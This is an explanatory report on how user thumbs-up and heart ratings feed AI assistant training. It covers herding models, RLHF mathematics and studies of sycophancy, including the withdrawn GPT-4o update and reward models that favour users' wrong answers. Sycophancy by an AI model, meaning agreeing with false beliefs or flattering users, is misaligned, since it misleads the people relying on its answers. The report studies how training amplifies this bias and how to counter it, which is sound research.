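# Herding and social proof in user feedback used to train AI assistants

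## How user ratings become training reward, and where other people's opinions can enter

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Meta's assistant also offers a heart. Companies can train on these ratings so that later versions produce more of what earlier users approved. When people rate other things, such as songs or online comments, they lean towards opinions they can already see, which social scientists call herding. An item that happens to be popular early can stay popular because of this. If users also herd when they rate AI assistants, training could turn a chance early preference into a lasting trait of the product. The trait that causes the most concern is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with people or flatter them when it should correct them.

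People can only copy opinions they encounter, so herding depends a good deal on how companies collect ratings and what they do with them afterwards.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. The resulting "base model" continues whatever text it receives, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. The process that turns this model into an assistant is called post-training, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard version into three stages.

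Developers first show the model instructions paired with good responses and train it to imitate those responses. InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, learned from roughly 13,000 such examples written by people, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers; newer systems often use millions, some of them machine-written.

Next comes the reward model. The half-trained assistant writes several answers to the same prompt, people compare them, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. It gives each answer a single number, r. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

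P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, even if those people disagreed with one another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the score as a hidden quantity that developers infer from noisy preferences, which may also differ from person to person.

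The last stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually limits how much this training changes the assistant, because optimizing too hard for the score produces answers that score well but read badly. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization.

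For some tasks, a program can judge a response without relying on anyone's taste, by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training in which such a program replaces the human or learned judge. User ratings matter most for tasks that no program can check, such as personal advice, comments on a draft and ordinary conversation, where flattery is also easiest to get away with.

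Companies seldom rely on one reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things that its rewards try to capture, among them correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer, and adds that their relative weights shape the final behaviour. In the simplest arrangement the total is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × predicted user approval

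In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on a reward for predicted hearts, while keeping the weights on helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. At least two large companies have therefore used user reactions as one of several reward signals.

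### Annotators compare, users react

Most people who supply comparisons for reward models are paid annotators. They follow written guidelines and must choose between two or more answers to the same prompt. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers the chat characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of the characters' answers by how engaging they were, flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote the worst answers.

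A user of the finished product usually sees only one answer, isn't asked to rate it, and almost never does. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received a heart. Because they had no pairs of answers to compare, they trained a classifier on whether each answer got a heart (1) or not (0). The classifier outputs the probability that a new answer would get a heart.

This treats a missing rating as a label, but a missing rating may mean either that the answer was poor or that it was fine and the person moved on. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Among the minority who had never given feedback, the most common reason was that they had not known they could. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The sample was not representative, but these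 results give some reason to doubt that the people who rate answers are typical of those who read them.

A comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so anything they share (the topic, the user's mood, how well the conversation had been going) cancels out of r(A) − r(B). These factors don't cancel when a classifier predicts single reactions. Nie and colleagues found that the balance of positive to negative reactions varied a good deal between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer. They kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward and used predicted thumbs only to help select training examples.

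Unlike annotators' judgments, user reactions come from the people the product is for, while they are using it for their own purposes. Han and colleagues argue that guidelines written by researchers may miss what those people care about. The boundary between user reactions and annotation is not sharp, since ChatGPT has at times shown its users two answers side by side and asked which is better.

It is easier to establish what companies' policies let them do with user ratings than what they actually do. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may open the entire conversation to training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. The terms for business customers in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* are similar. Anthropic does not train on their conversations by default, but it may train on one that a customer has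 rated, and it stores that conversation for up to five years. Neither policy specifies whether a given rating becomes a reward or how much weight it would carry.

### Four terms

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with, flattering or validating someone when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. For example, a friend is being sycophantic if they call a shaky business plan brilliant because its owner is excited about it, but not if they praise a good plan.

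*Herding* means following earlier people's ratings or choices further than one's own judgement supports. For example, a diner herds if they think a soup deserves three stars but give it five because they see that its average is 4.8.

*Social proof* is taking other people's visible approval as evidence that something is good. A tourist who picks the fuller of two unfamiliar restaurants relies on it, often sensibly. Social proof and reluctance to stand out both cause herding.

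*Cumulative advantage* occurs when an early lead brings more exposure or approval, which enlarges the lead. For example, a bookshop puts last month's bestseller in the window, passers-by buy it because they see it there, and its sales keep it in the window. This can happen even if the buyers don't know or care that the book sold well before.

### One answer, one reader

On a rating site, many people vote on the same item, and each can see the running total of earlier votes. Experiments that planted a first vote have looked for herding under this condition, called a *visible rating*.

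In a chat with an assistant, the model normally writes a new answer each time, one person reads it, and that person's *private rating* goes only to the company. The user therefore sees no other ratings to copy. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe ChatGPT's feedback buttons as individual and one-way, and argue that the design discourages users from discussing an answer with each other. OpenAI piloted group chats, in which several people could read the same reply, but announced in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it would start winding them down on July 9, 2026.

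People's opinions are still pooled, but later, inside the reward model. Imagine that 20,000 people each ask an assistant about a different business plan. Half the answers open with praise and half go straight to the problems. Users give hearts to 12 of the praising answers and 8 of the others. Every answer is different, so none has more than one heart. But the reward model learns which features go with approval across all the answers. If the same pattern held across enough data, it would give higher scores to answers that open with a compliment, including answers about plans nobody has yet submitted. The 20 people who gave hearts would then have jointly influenced the assistant without knowing of one another.

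When voters copy each other, a hundred votes may carry little more information than the first few, and an early mistake can spread. Private ratings avoid this problem because one user's accidental rating doesn't influence the next user's, and such accidents tend to cancel out across many users. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that most users share. More ratings only measure it more precisely, and the reward model then applies it to every response it scores.

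### Where other people's opinions could still get in

To distinguish herding in the strict sense from related effects, we can ask whether a person would have given a different rating if earlier people's opinions had been hidden. Those opinions might reach the training data by at least four routes, and the answer depends on the route.

Other people's opinions can enter most plainly through votes that are visible before someone rates. Grok, the assistant made by xAI, answers publicly on the social network X when a user mentions it in a post, and its replies collect views and likes as other posts do. X tells users that it may share public posts and data about their engagement with xAI for training, but it does not say that likes serve as reward. If they did, or if a company trained on votes from a public forum, anyone swayed by the existing count would be herding in the full sense. *Grok in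 the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, which leaves little room for earlier likes to influence later ones on a typical reply, though the few replies that spread widely could be different.

Popularity can also affect what gets rated. Where people choose among chat characters, popular characters produce more conversations and so more training data. Nie and colleagues limited each character to 3% of the conversations they selected, to stop a few from dominating. Unequal exposure can produce cumulative advantage, but it is not herding if each person judges the character independently. Someone who picks a character because a counter shows that thousands of others did is herding in that choice, even if they then rate the character independently. A style shown ten times as often collects about ten times as many hearts,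 but a classifier like Meta's estimates hearts per answer, and that rate need not change. The raw count matters if developers train only on answers that users liked, or if other styles become so rare that the reward model has few examples of them to learn from.

Retraining by itself makes some styles of answer rare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that companies usually repeat the three stages, updating the preference data and the reward models. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions, each time drawing fresh training data from recent conversations. If users of one version reward a style, the next version uses it more, and its users react to a narrower range of answers. Earlier users' approval has then changed what later users see, but later users may still judge it independently, so this doesn't meet the test for herding. It can become cumulative advantage if being common helps a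 style win further approval, for instance because people come to expect it or no longer see the alternative. If users tire of the style instead, retraining can make it less common.

Someone who has read for weeks that an assistant is brilliant may also be more likely to give its answers a thumbs-up. That would be social proof, and it would count as herding if the reputation moved the rating beyond the person's own view of the answer, even though the copied opinion is about the product. About a fifth of the people Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed had shared feedback on ChatGPT elsewhere, most often on X, so opinions do circulate, but the survey did not test whether they change other people's ratings. A good general reputation should raise ratings of agreeable and critical answers alike, which gives the reward model no reason to prefer agreement. Reputation would favour sycophancy only if people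 had come to admire the assistant for its warmth in particular.

All four routes depend on other people, but a user can also like agreement without any outside influence. The first person to try an assistant, with no votes on the screen and no reputation to go on, may still press the heart when it praises their poem and do nothing when it points out the weak second verse. If a million people do this separately, the reward model will learn to favour praise, and the data may look much as they would if everyone had copied an early enthusiast. The remedies differ, though, because hiding vote counts stops people from copying them but doesn't change how much users like praise.

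A finding that agreeable answers get more approval than honest corrections is weak evidence about herding. Researchers also need to measure how much of that gap would remain if users rated answers without seeing other people's opinions and were equally likely to see either kind, and whether repeated training on those ratings widens or narrows the gap.

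## The theory of herding: when an early lead persists and when it is corrected

A restaurant that fills up on opening night because of one lucky review may be half empty a month later, or it may stay full for years. Economists, sociologists and mathematicians have built simple models of when such an early lead lasts. The same models help to work out what would happen to a style of answer that was popular when a company began training an AI assistant on user ratings.

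### Information cascades

In an *information cascade*, people rationally ignore their own information and copy those before them. Two papers introduced the idea independently in 1992. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip. All the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second person can tell that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels her own tip for B, so she relies on the initial odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 people therefore eat at A, although their combined tips make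 it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often people end up copying the wrong choice. Suppose people choose one at a time between two apps, A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They can see earlier people's choices but not their signals, and they toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

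Say that A is in fact better. Ann chooses first and follows her signal, so she picks A with probability 0.7. Bob can infer Ann's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with it, he makes the same choice; if it disagrees, the two cancel and he tosses a coin. This gives three possible results after two people:

- Both pick A: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595
- Both pick B: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195
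- They split: 0.21

Carol chooses next. Ann and Bob both pick A with probability 0.595 when A is better and 0.195 when B is better, so if both picked A, their choices favour A by about 3 to 1. A signal for B favours B by only 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, so Carol picks A whatever her signal, and a cascade begins. Dan knows that Carol's choice revealed nothing about her signal, so he learns no more from the earlier choices than she did. He also picks A, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob chose differently, their signals must have differed and cancel out, so Carol follows her own signal, as Ann did.

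Each further pair of people has the same 21% chance of splitting, so the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. Almost every sequence ends in a cascade, and the proportion that end in the wrong one is 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), about a quarter. For signals that are right with probability p, the general formula is:

P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

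Someone acting alone would be right 70% of the time, and watching any number of predecessors raises this only to about 75%. If people could see one another's signals, a large crowd would be right almost every time. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) show that in this model people who see only choices always get less than half of the improvement they would get from seeing the signals.

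Better information can even make the crowd less accurate. If everyone knows that Ann is slightly better informed than the rest, Bob and everyone else defer to her even when their own signals disagree. The whole crowd then relies on one signal and is right about 70% of the time. Banerjee shows that a large population can do better if the first few people choose without seeing each other's choices. The 2021 review gives an example of limiting the influence of people whom others would follow. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in order from least to most senior.

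A cascade is also easy to break because, however many people have joined it, the evidence behind it is still only the last few choices made before it began. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of outside information when signals are right 75% of the time. Without any, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% if on average one extra signal becomes public per thousand people, and to 98% if ten do.

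These results depend on how little a choice reveals. Ann's choice of A doesn't show whether she was nearly certain or barely persuaded. If people responded on a continuous scale, and adjusted their responses to even slight shifts in their beliefs, later people could work out what earlier people knew and cascades would not form. A thumbs-up is about as coarse as a response can be. People also don't need to see the whole sequence of earlier choices. In this model, the difference between the totals for the two options is enough to start a cascade, and a vote count can show that difference.

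The model also assumes that everyone wants to find the same right choice, and that people choose before they have tried the options. Someone rating an assistant's answer has already read it and gains nothing by matching the majority. Cascades therefore seem to describe how people choose an app or a chat character better than how they rate a reply. An exception might be a user who can't tell whether a medical answer is correct and takes its visible likes as evidence, though a cascade cannot start if ratings are private.

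### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied, partly to describe the spread of disease. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same colour.

If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. After two draws, the urn holds one, two or three red balls, each with probability 1/3. After any number of draws, every possible number of red balls is equally likely. As Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, red's share settles over time at a random value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

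The early draws matter most because the urn is still small. The first draw moves red's share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share also has no tendency to return to 50%, because its expected value after the next draw always equals its current value.

Luck matters much less if the urn starts with many balls. With 100 of each colour at the start, red's final share lies between about 43% and 57% in 95% of runs. Similarly, if a company starts with many thousands of ratings for each style of answer, a few accidental hearts would have little effect. Chance would matter more in a small trial with a few dozen hearts.

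Pemantle describes how the economist W. Brian Arthur applied urn models to competing technologies in the 1980s. If new buyers choose between two equally good computers in proportion to the number of people who already own each, the market shares behave like the shares of each colour in Pólya's urn. If the pull of popularity is stronger than proportional, one product takes the whole market, and it can be the worse one. For example, if each product's pull grows with the square of its share, a product with 60% of the market gets 69% of the next sales, and its lead keeps growing. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) notes that in the urn version of this rule, only one colour is drawn after some point.

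A small change to the urn can have the opposite effect. Suppose each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. Red's share then eventually returns to 50%, whatever happened in the early draws. But Pemantle's formula implies that halving the imbalance would take roughly 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws as have already been made. A proof that a lead eventually disappears may therefore be useless for predicting what happens over the months or years that a company cares about.

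### When a lead shrinks

The colours in Pólya's urn are equally good, but van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, asks what happens when the leading option is inferior. He calls option B better than option A if at least half of people would choose B when they can't see earlier choices, or when those choices are evenly split. An option that is better in this sense could still be less accurate or less useful.

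For A to lock in, the following has to hold:

P(next person picks A) ≥ A's share of all choices so far

A's majority can shrink even if most people keep choosing A. If A has 95% of past choices and the next person picks it with probability 80%, its share falls on average, so the person after that tends to see a smaller majority.

In van de Rijt's worked example, only 15% of people would choose A over B if they judged alone, but by accident 95% of the early choosers did. If later people weigh their own taste and the crowd equally, they choose A 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. Once this second group is as large as the first, A's overall share is down to 75%. The next group chooses A only 45% of the time, halfway between 15% and 75%, so most new choices now go to B. A's share keeps falling until it is near 15%.

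The equal weighting is arbitrary, but the direction doesn't depend on it. If people give weight w to the crowd and the rest to their own taste, then:

P(next person picks A) = w × A's share + (1 − w) × A's support among people judging alone

As long as w is below 1, this is less than A's share whenever that share exceeds A's natural support. But the weight affects how quickly A's lead shrinks. A falls below half once the total number of choices reaches about five times the original crowd when w is 0.5, and about 3,900 times when w is 0.9. People could therefore keep choosing the inferior option for a very long time even as its lead shrank.

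An inferior option can lock in through copying alone only if people respond to popularity more than proportionately, at least over some range. For instance, they might ignore a 60% majority but almost all follow a 90% one. Carol's behaviour is an extreme case, because two matching choices are enough to make her and everyone after her choose the same app. Pólya's urn is on the boundary, since the chance of drawing red always equals red's share. Van de Rijt reanalysed earlier experiments, ran a new one, and concluded that people usually copy too weakly to keep an inferior option in the lead.

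Van de Rijt's argument assumes that people can choose the unpopular option as easily as the popular one. Suppose each person sees two recommendations, drawn at random from earlier choices, and has a choice only if they differ. If A has 95% of past choices, about 90% of people see A twice and have to take it, while 9.5% see both options. If 55% of those who see both pick A, its overall chance of being chosen is about 95.5%, and its lead grows slightly. When everyone had a free choice and 55% picked A, its lead collapsed. Unequal exposure greatly reduces the copying needed for lock-in, and in van de Rijt's own experiment lock-in occurred only when he added a restriction of this kind.

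Paying some attention to popularity can also help people find good things. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated a market of 1,000 items in which each choice followed either an item's quality or its place in a popularity ranking. When the ranking barely steered people towards the top, or steered them almost entirely to the first few items, choosing by popularity tended to lower the average quality of their choices. Between these extremes, average quality was highest when people chose by popularity about 30% of the time. Like van de Rijt, they define quality as what people would choose without seeing popularity, so their result can't show whether popular items are good in any other sense.

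### What retraining could do to an early lead

Retraining can carry an early lead forward even if every rating is private. The following example and its numbers are invented for this report and do not describe any company's training.

Suppose that an assistant answers in either an agreeable or a blunter style. Users give a thumbs-up to 6% of the agreeable answers and 5% of the blunter ones. The company collects the answers that earned a thumbs-up and trains the next version to imitate them. If the first version writes 1,000 answers in each style, 60 agreeable and 50 blunter ones go into the training data, so the second version is agreeable 60/110, or about 55%, of the time. The odds of an agreeable answer have risen from 1 to 1.2, and each further round multiplies them by 1.2 again:

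odds after n rounds = starting odds × 1.2ⁿ

After ten rounds the odds are about 6.2 to 1, and 86% of answers are agreeable.

Users in this example are choosing by taste, not herding. The agreeable style wins from any starting share above zero. Even if 90% of the first version's answers were blunt, the agreeable style would overtake the blunt one in the thirteenth round. It is the "better" style by van de Rijt's definition, because users judging alone approve of it more often. Self-correction therefore doesn't protect against sycophancy that users like, and it would make an assistant that started out blunt more agreeable.

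The outcome is different if the company rewards each style according to its total number of thumbs-up. Suppose that each round multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two totals, where before it was the ratio of the two rates. Exposure now counts twice, because the more common style begins the round with a larger share and then also gets a larger reward for having been shown more:

new odds = old odds × (1.2 × old odds)

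Under this rule the agreeable style takes over only if it starts with more than about 45% of answers. Below that, the blunter style takes over, although users approve of it less often. The table gives the percentage of agreeable answers under each rule.

| What the reward follows | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up per answer | 50% | 55% | 63% | 71% | 86% |
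| Thumbs-up per answer | 40% | 44% | 54% | 62% | 80% |
| Total thumbs-up | 50% | 55% | 78% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Total thumbs-up | 40% | 35% | 12% | under 1% | under 1% |

A company can use totals without causing this runaway effect. When it imitates liked answers, as in the first version of the example, the more common style also supplies more of the training data, but that only reproduces the existing mix. The mix changes because the approval rates differ. If they were equal, the mix would stay about the same, so an early accidental lead would persist without growing, much as in Pólya's urn.

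Keeping old data slows the shift toward the better option. Pemantle analyses an urn for assigning patients to treatments, in which each success adds a ball for the treatment used and a failure adds nothing. The more successful treatment always dominates eventually, but with success rates of 6% and 5%, halving the chance of using the worse one takes 64 times as many trials. A company that added liked answers to an ever-growing pool, and chose styles in proportion to that pool, would see a similarly slow shift. Drawing fresh data for each version, as Nie and colleagues did for Meta's chat characters, lets a difference in approval take effect much faster.

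The 86% also depends on the effect compounding from one version to the next. If the company went back to the original model each time and applied the factor of 1.2 once, the odds would stay at 1.2 to 1. Other rewards could reverse the trend. If a reward for accuracy multiplied the odds of an agreeable answer by 0.8 in each round, the net factor would be 0.96 and the agreeable style would slowly decline.

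Constant approval rates are probably the least realistic assumption. If users tired of agreeable answers, approval of those answers might fall steadily from 6.5% when they were rare to 4.5% when every answer was agreeable. It would equal the blunter style's 5% when 75% of answers were agreeable, and the mix would settle there from any starting point. If approval instead rose from 4% to 6% as agreeable answers spread, the agreeable style would win only if it started with more than half of the answers. An early lead would then decide the outcome, even though the company rewarded approval per answer and kept every rating private.

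A developer could try to distinguish these possibilities by running the same retraining from two starting mixes. If the two assistants became more alike, users' own preferences would be the likely cause. If they moved apart, the developer would have reason to suspect exposure or familiarity. The runs would have to be fairly long, because even under selection by taste, the assistants that start at 50% and 40% are still six points apart after ten rounds.

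## How reward learning amplifies a small bias towards agreement

In the retraining example, each round multiplied the odds of an agreeable answer by 1.2, a number picked for convenience. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what that multiplier depends on when a company trains a reward model on people's comparisons and then trains an assistant to score highly on it, a process usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The multiplier can be large even if raters lean only slightly towards agreement.

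### Training as reweighting

Shapira and colleagues count an answer as sycophantic if the user's message conveys a false belief and the answer endorses it. The user may state the belief outright or imply it in the way they frame a question. For a prompt x and an answer y, A(x, y) is 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The sycophancy of a model π is then its average rate of agreement:

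S(π) = average, over prompts that convey a false belief, of P(π's answer agrees)

A wrong answer to a neutral question doesn't count, because the user expressed no belief to agree with.

Here the base model is the assistant just before reinforcement learning, and the number β sets how hard training pushes for reward against the penalty for changing that model. If training worked perfectly, it would produce this model:

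trained probability of y = base probability of y × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, training invents no new answers and only changes how common the existing ones are. The effect on agreement follows exactly:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

We compute the covariance over the base model's answers. Training makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a larger average weight, e^(βr), than the correcting ones. We average the right-hand side over all false-belief prompts to get the change in S(π).

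The result is easier to use in terms of odds:

new odds of agreement = old odds × (average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

Suppose 40% of the base model's answers agree with a user's false belief and 60% correct it. Every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one, and β is 5. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7, which raises them from 0.67 to 1.81, so about 64% of the trained model's answers agree. If raters had copied visible votes for agreement and this had widened the gap to 0.3, the odds would be multiplied by about 4.5 and about 75% of answers would agree. These figures are only illustrative. No study has measured whether copied votes widen the gap, and the value of β is arbitrary because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

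The effect also depends on how often the base model agrees before this training. If only 2% of its answers agreed, the gap of 0.2 would raise that to about 5%. Training has little to amplify if the model already answers a question the same way whatever the user believes.

As in the retraining example, a reward for accuracy could offset the bias towards agreement. To cancel it here, the weighted accuracy reward would have to be 0.2 higher for corrections than for agreement.

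If β is small, the formula simplifies to:

change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers)

where p is the base model's rate of agreement. Under weak optimisation, then, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap.

Under strong optimisation, the kind of answer with the higher average score can become less common, because the exponential gives so much weight to the very highest scores. Suppose that all agreeing answers score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% are superb and score 3. Agreement then has a much higher average score. Starting from 40%, agreement rises to about 60% when β is 1, but falls to about 14% when β is 3, because the few superb corrections dominate. Similarly, a few exceptionally charming agreeable answers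 can make agreement more common even when corrections score better on average.

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training, by having the assistant write N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues show that:

change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Only the answers' ranking matters, not the distance between their scores. In the example above, every agreeing answer outranks every correction, so the highest-scoring answer agrees unless all N answers are corrections. It therefore agrees 64% of the time with two answers and 87% with four, whether the gap is 0.2 or 0.3. With real reward models, the two groups' scores overlap, so a wider gap would usually change some rankings.

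### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Optimisation can only amplify a bias towards agreement that the reward already contains. Shapira and colleagues trace this bias to *mixed pairs*, comparisons where one answer agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. Their measure of rater bias, B, is the average, across mixed pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the mean reward gap between the agreeing and correcting answers.

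The original bias can be small. A reward model would learn a gap of 0.2 if raters preferred the agreeing answer in 55% of mixed pairs, and a gap of 0.3 if they preferred it in about 57%. In the worked example, the 55% preference raises the assistant's rate of agreement from 40% to 64%. Shifting another 2.5% of the raters' choices towards agreement adds about ten percentage points more.

However, agreement can win most comparisons without creating a positive gap. Suppose raters prefer most agreeing answers (90%) to a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 2% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of mixed pairs, but the gap, B, is slightly negative because the fawning answers lose so often that their implied scores are very low.

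The Bradley–Terry formula never fits real choices perfectly, and a poor enough fit can reverse the sign of the gap. Shapira and colleagues give an error bound below which this cannot happen. For example, if all the true and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 20% and 80%, a bias of 0.2 always produces a positive gap when the predictions are off by less than 3.2 percentage points on average.

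The results about reweighting hold for any reward, including one learned from thumbs and hearts. The results about mixed pairs don't apply directly, because thumbs and hearts are reactions to single answers. In the earlier retraining example, users gave a thumbs-up to 6% of agreeable answers and 5% of blunter ones. If a company used the log-odds of a thumbs-up as its reward, the reward gap between the two kinds of answer would be about 0.19, almost the same as in the worked example. If it used the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, the gap would be only 0.01, and β would have to be about 19 times as large to have the same effect.

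Raters may lean towards agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the belief. They may also hold the same false belief and prefer the answer that matches it. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues call this the author-coupling conjecture and haven't tested it. It applies directly to user feedback, since the person who rates an assistant's answer is normally the person who asked the question.

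Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how much answers validated the user in three public datasets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. In many cases, the preference for validation was strongest where the user was right.

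The datasets differed most on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, where the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This fits the author-coupling conjecture, because Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and raters, and the largest overall difference was in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers only played the part of the user. The results still count against the idea that raters everywhere prefer flattery.

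Companies often check the quality of ratings by looking at whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this check can miss bias from shared working conditions, which may push many raters in the same direction. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the raters judged well.

### Tilt in existing reward models

To find out how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took questions from SycophancyEval, a test set that adds a user's opinion to questions from sources such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. In the others, the assistant has already answered, and the user objects and asks whether it is sure.

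A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, 64 with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons (DeBERTa-v3, OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B) then scored all the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

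The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The share of tilted prompts isn't enough to determine whether training would make an assistant more sycophantic overall, because that also depends on the size of the reward gaps in each direction and how often the assistant agrees to begin with.

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They separated the prompts where the reward favoured agreement from those where it favoured disagreement, then ran best-of-N on answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement with the user became more common in the first group and less common in the second. They also compared versions of Llama 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and the later version was more sycophantic. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it is much weaker evidence than the best-of-N test.

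The instructions used to produce the two sets of answers probably changed more than whether they agreed with the user. Answers written to support the user may also be warmer, more confident or of a different length. The experiment didn't control for this, so some of the measured gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging style. This affects the explanation for the gap more than the prediction that training will amplify agreement. If agreeing answers tend to be encouraging when the model writes freely, rewarding encouragement will still make agreement more common.

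Newer reward models also have this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user and measured how often the reward model preferred the suggested answer. An ideal reward model would never prefer a wrong suggestion and would always prefer a correct one.

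| Reward model | Preferred the user's wrong answer | Preferred the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Skywork-Llama-8B topped a public ranking of reward models at the time, yet a wrong suggestion changed its preference on almost a third of the questions it had got right. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes closest to plain deference, since it nearly always accepted a right answer and usually accepted a wrong one. A correct suggestion also led DeBERTa to the wrong answer on 40% of questions, so it may react badly to any added text, and the 63% probably overstates its preference for agreement.

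These tests cover questions with a known answer, so they don't measure how the same models would score praise for a weak business plan. In contrast, *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, found that a Skywork model and ArmoRM both strongly penalised sycophancy. But it used only two pairs of answers, far too few to outweigh results from thousands of questions.

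### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest λ that stops training from raising agreement on a given prompt is:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

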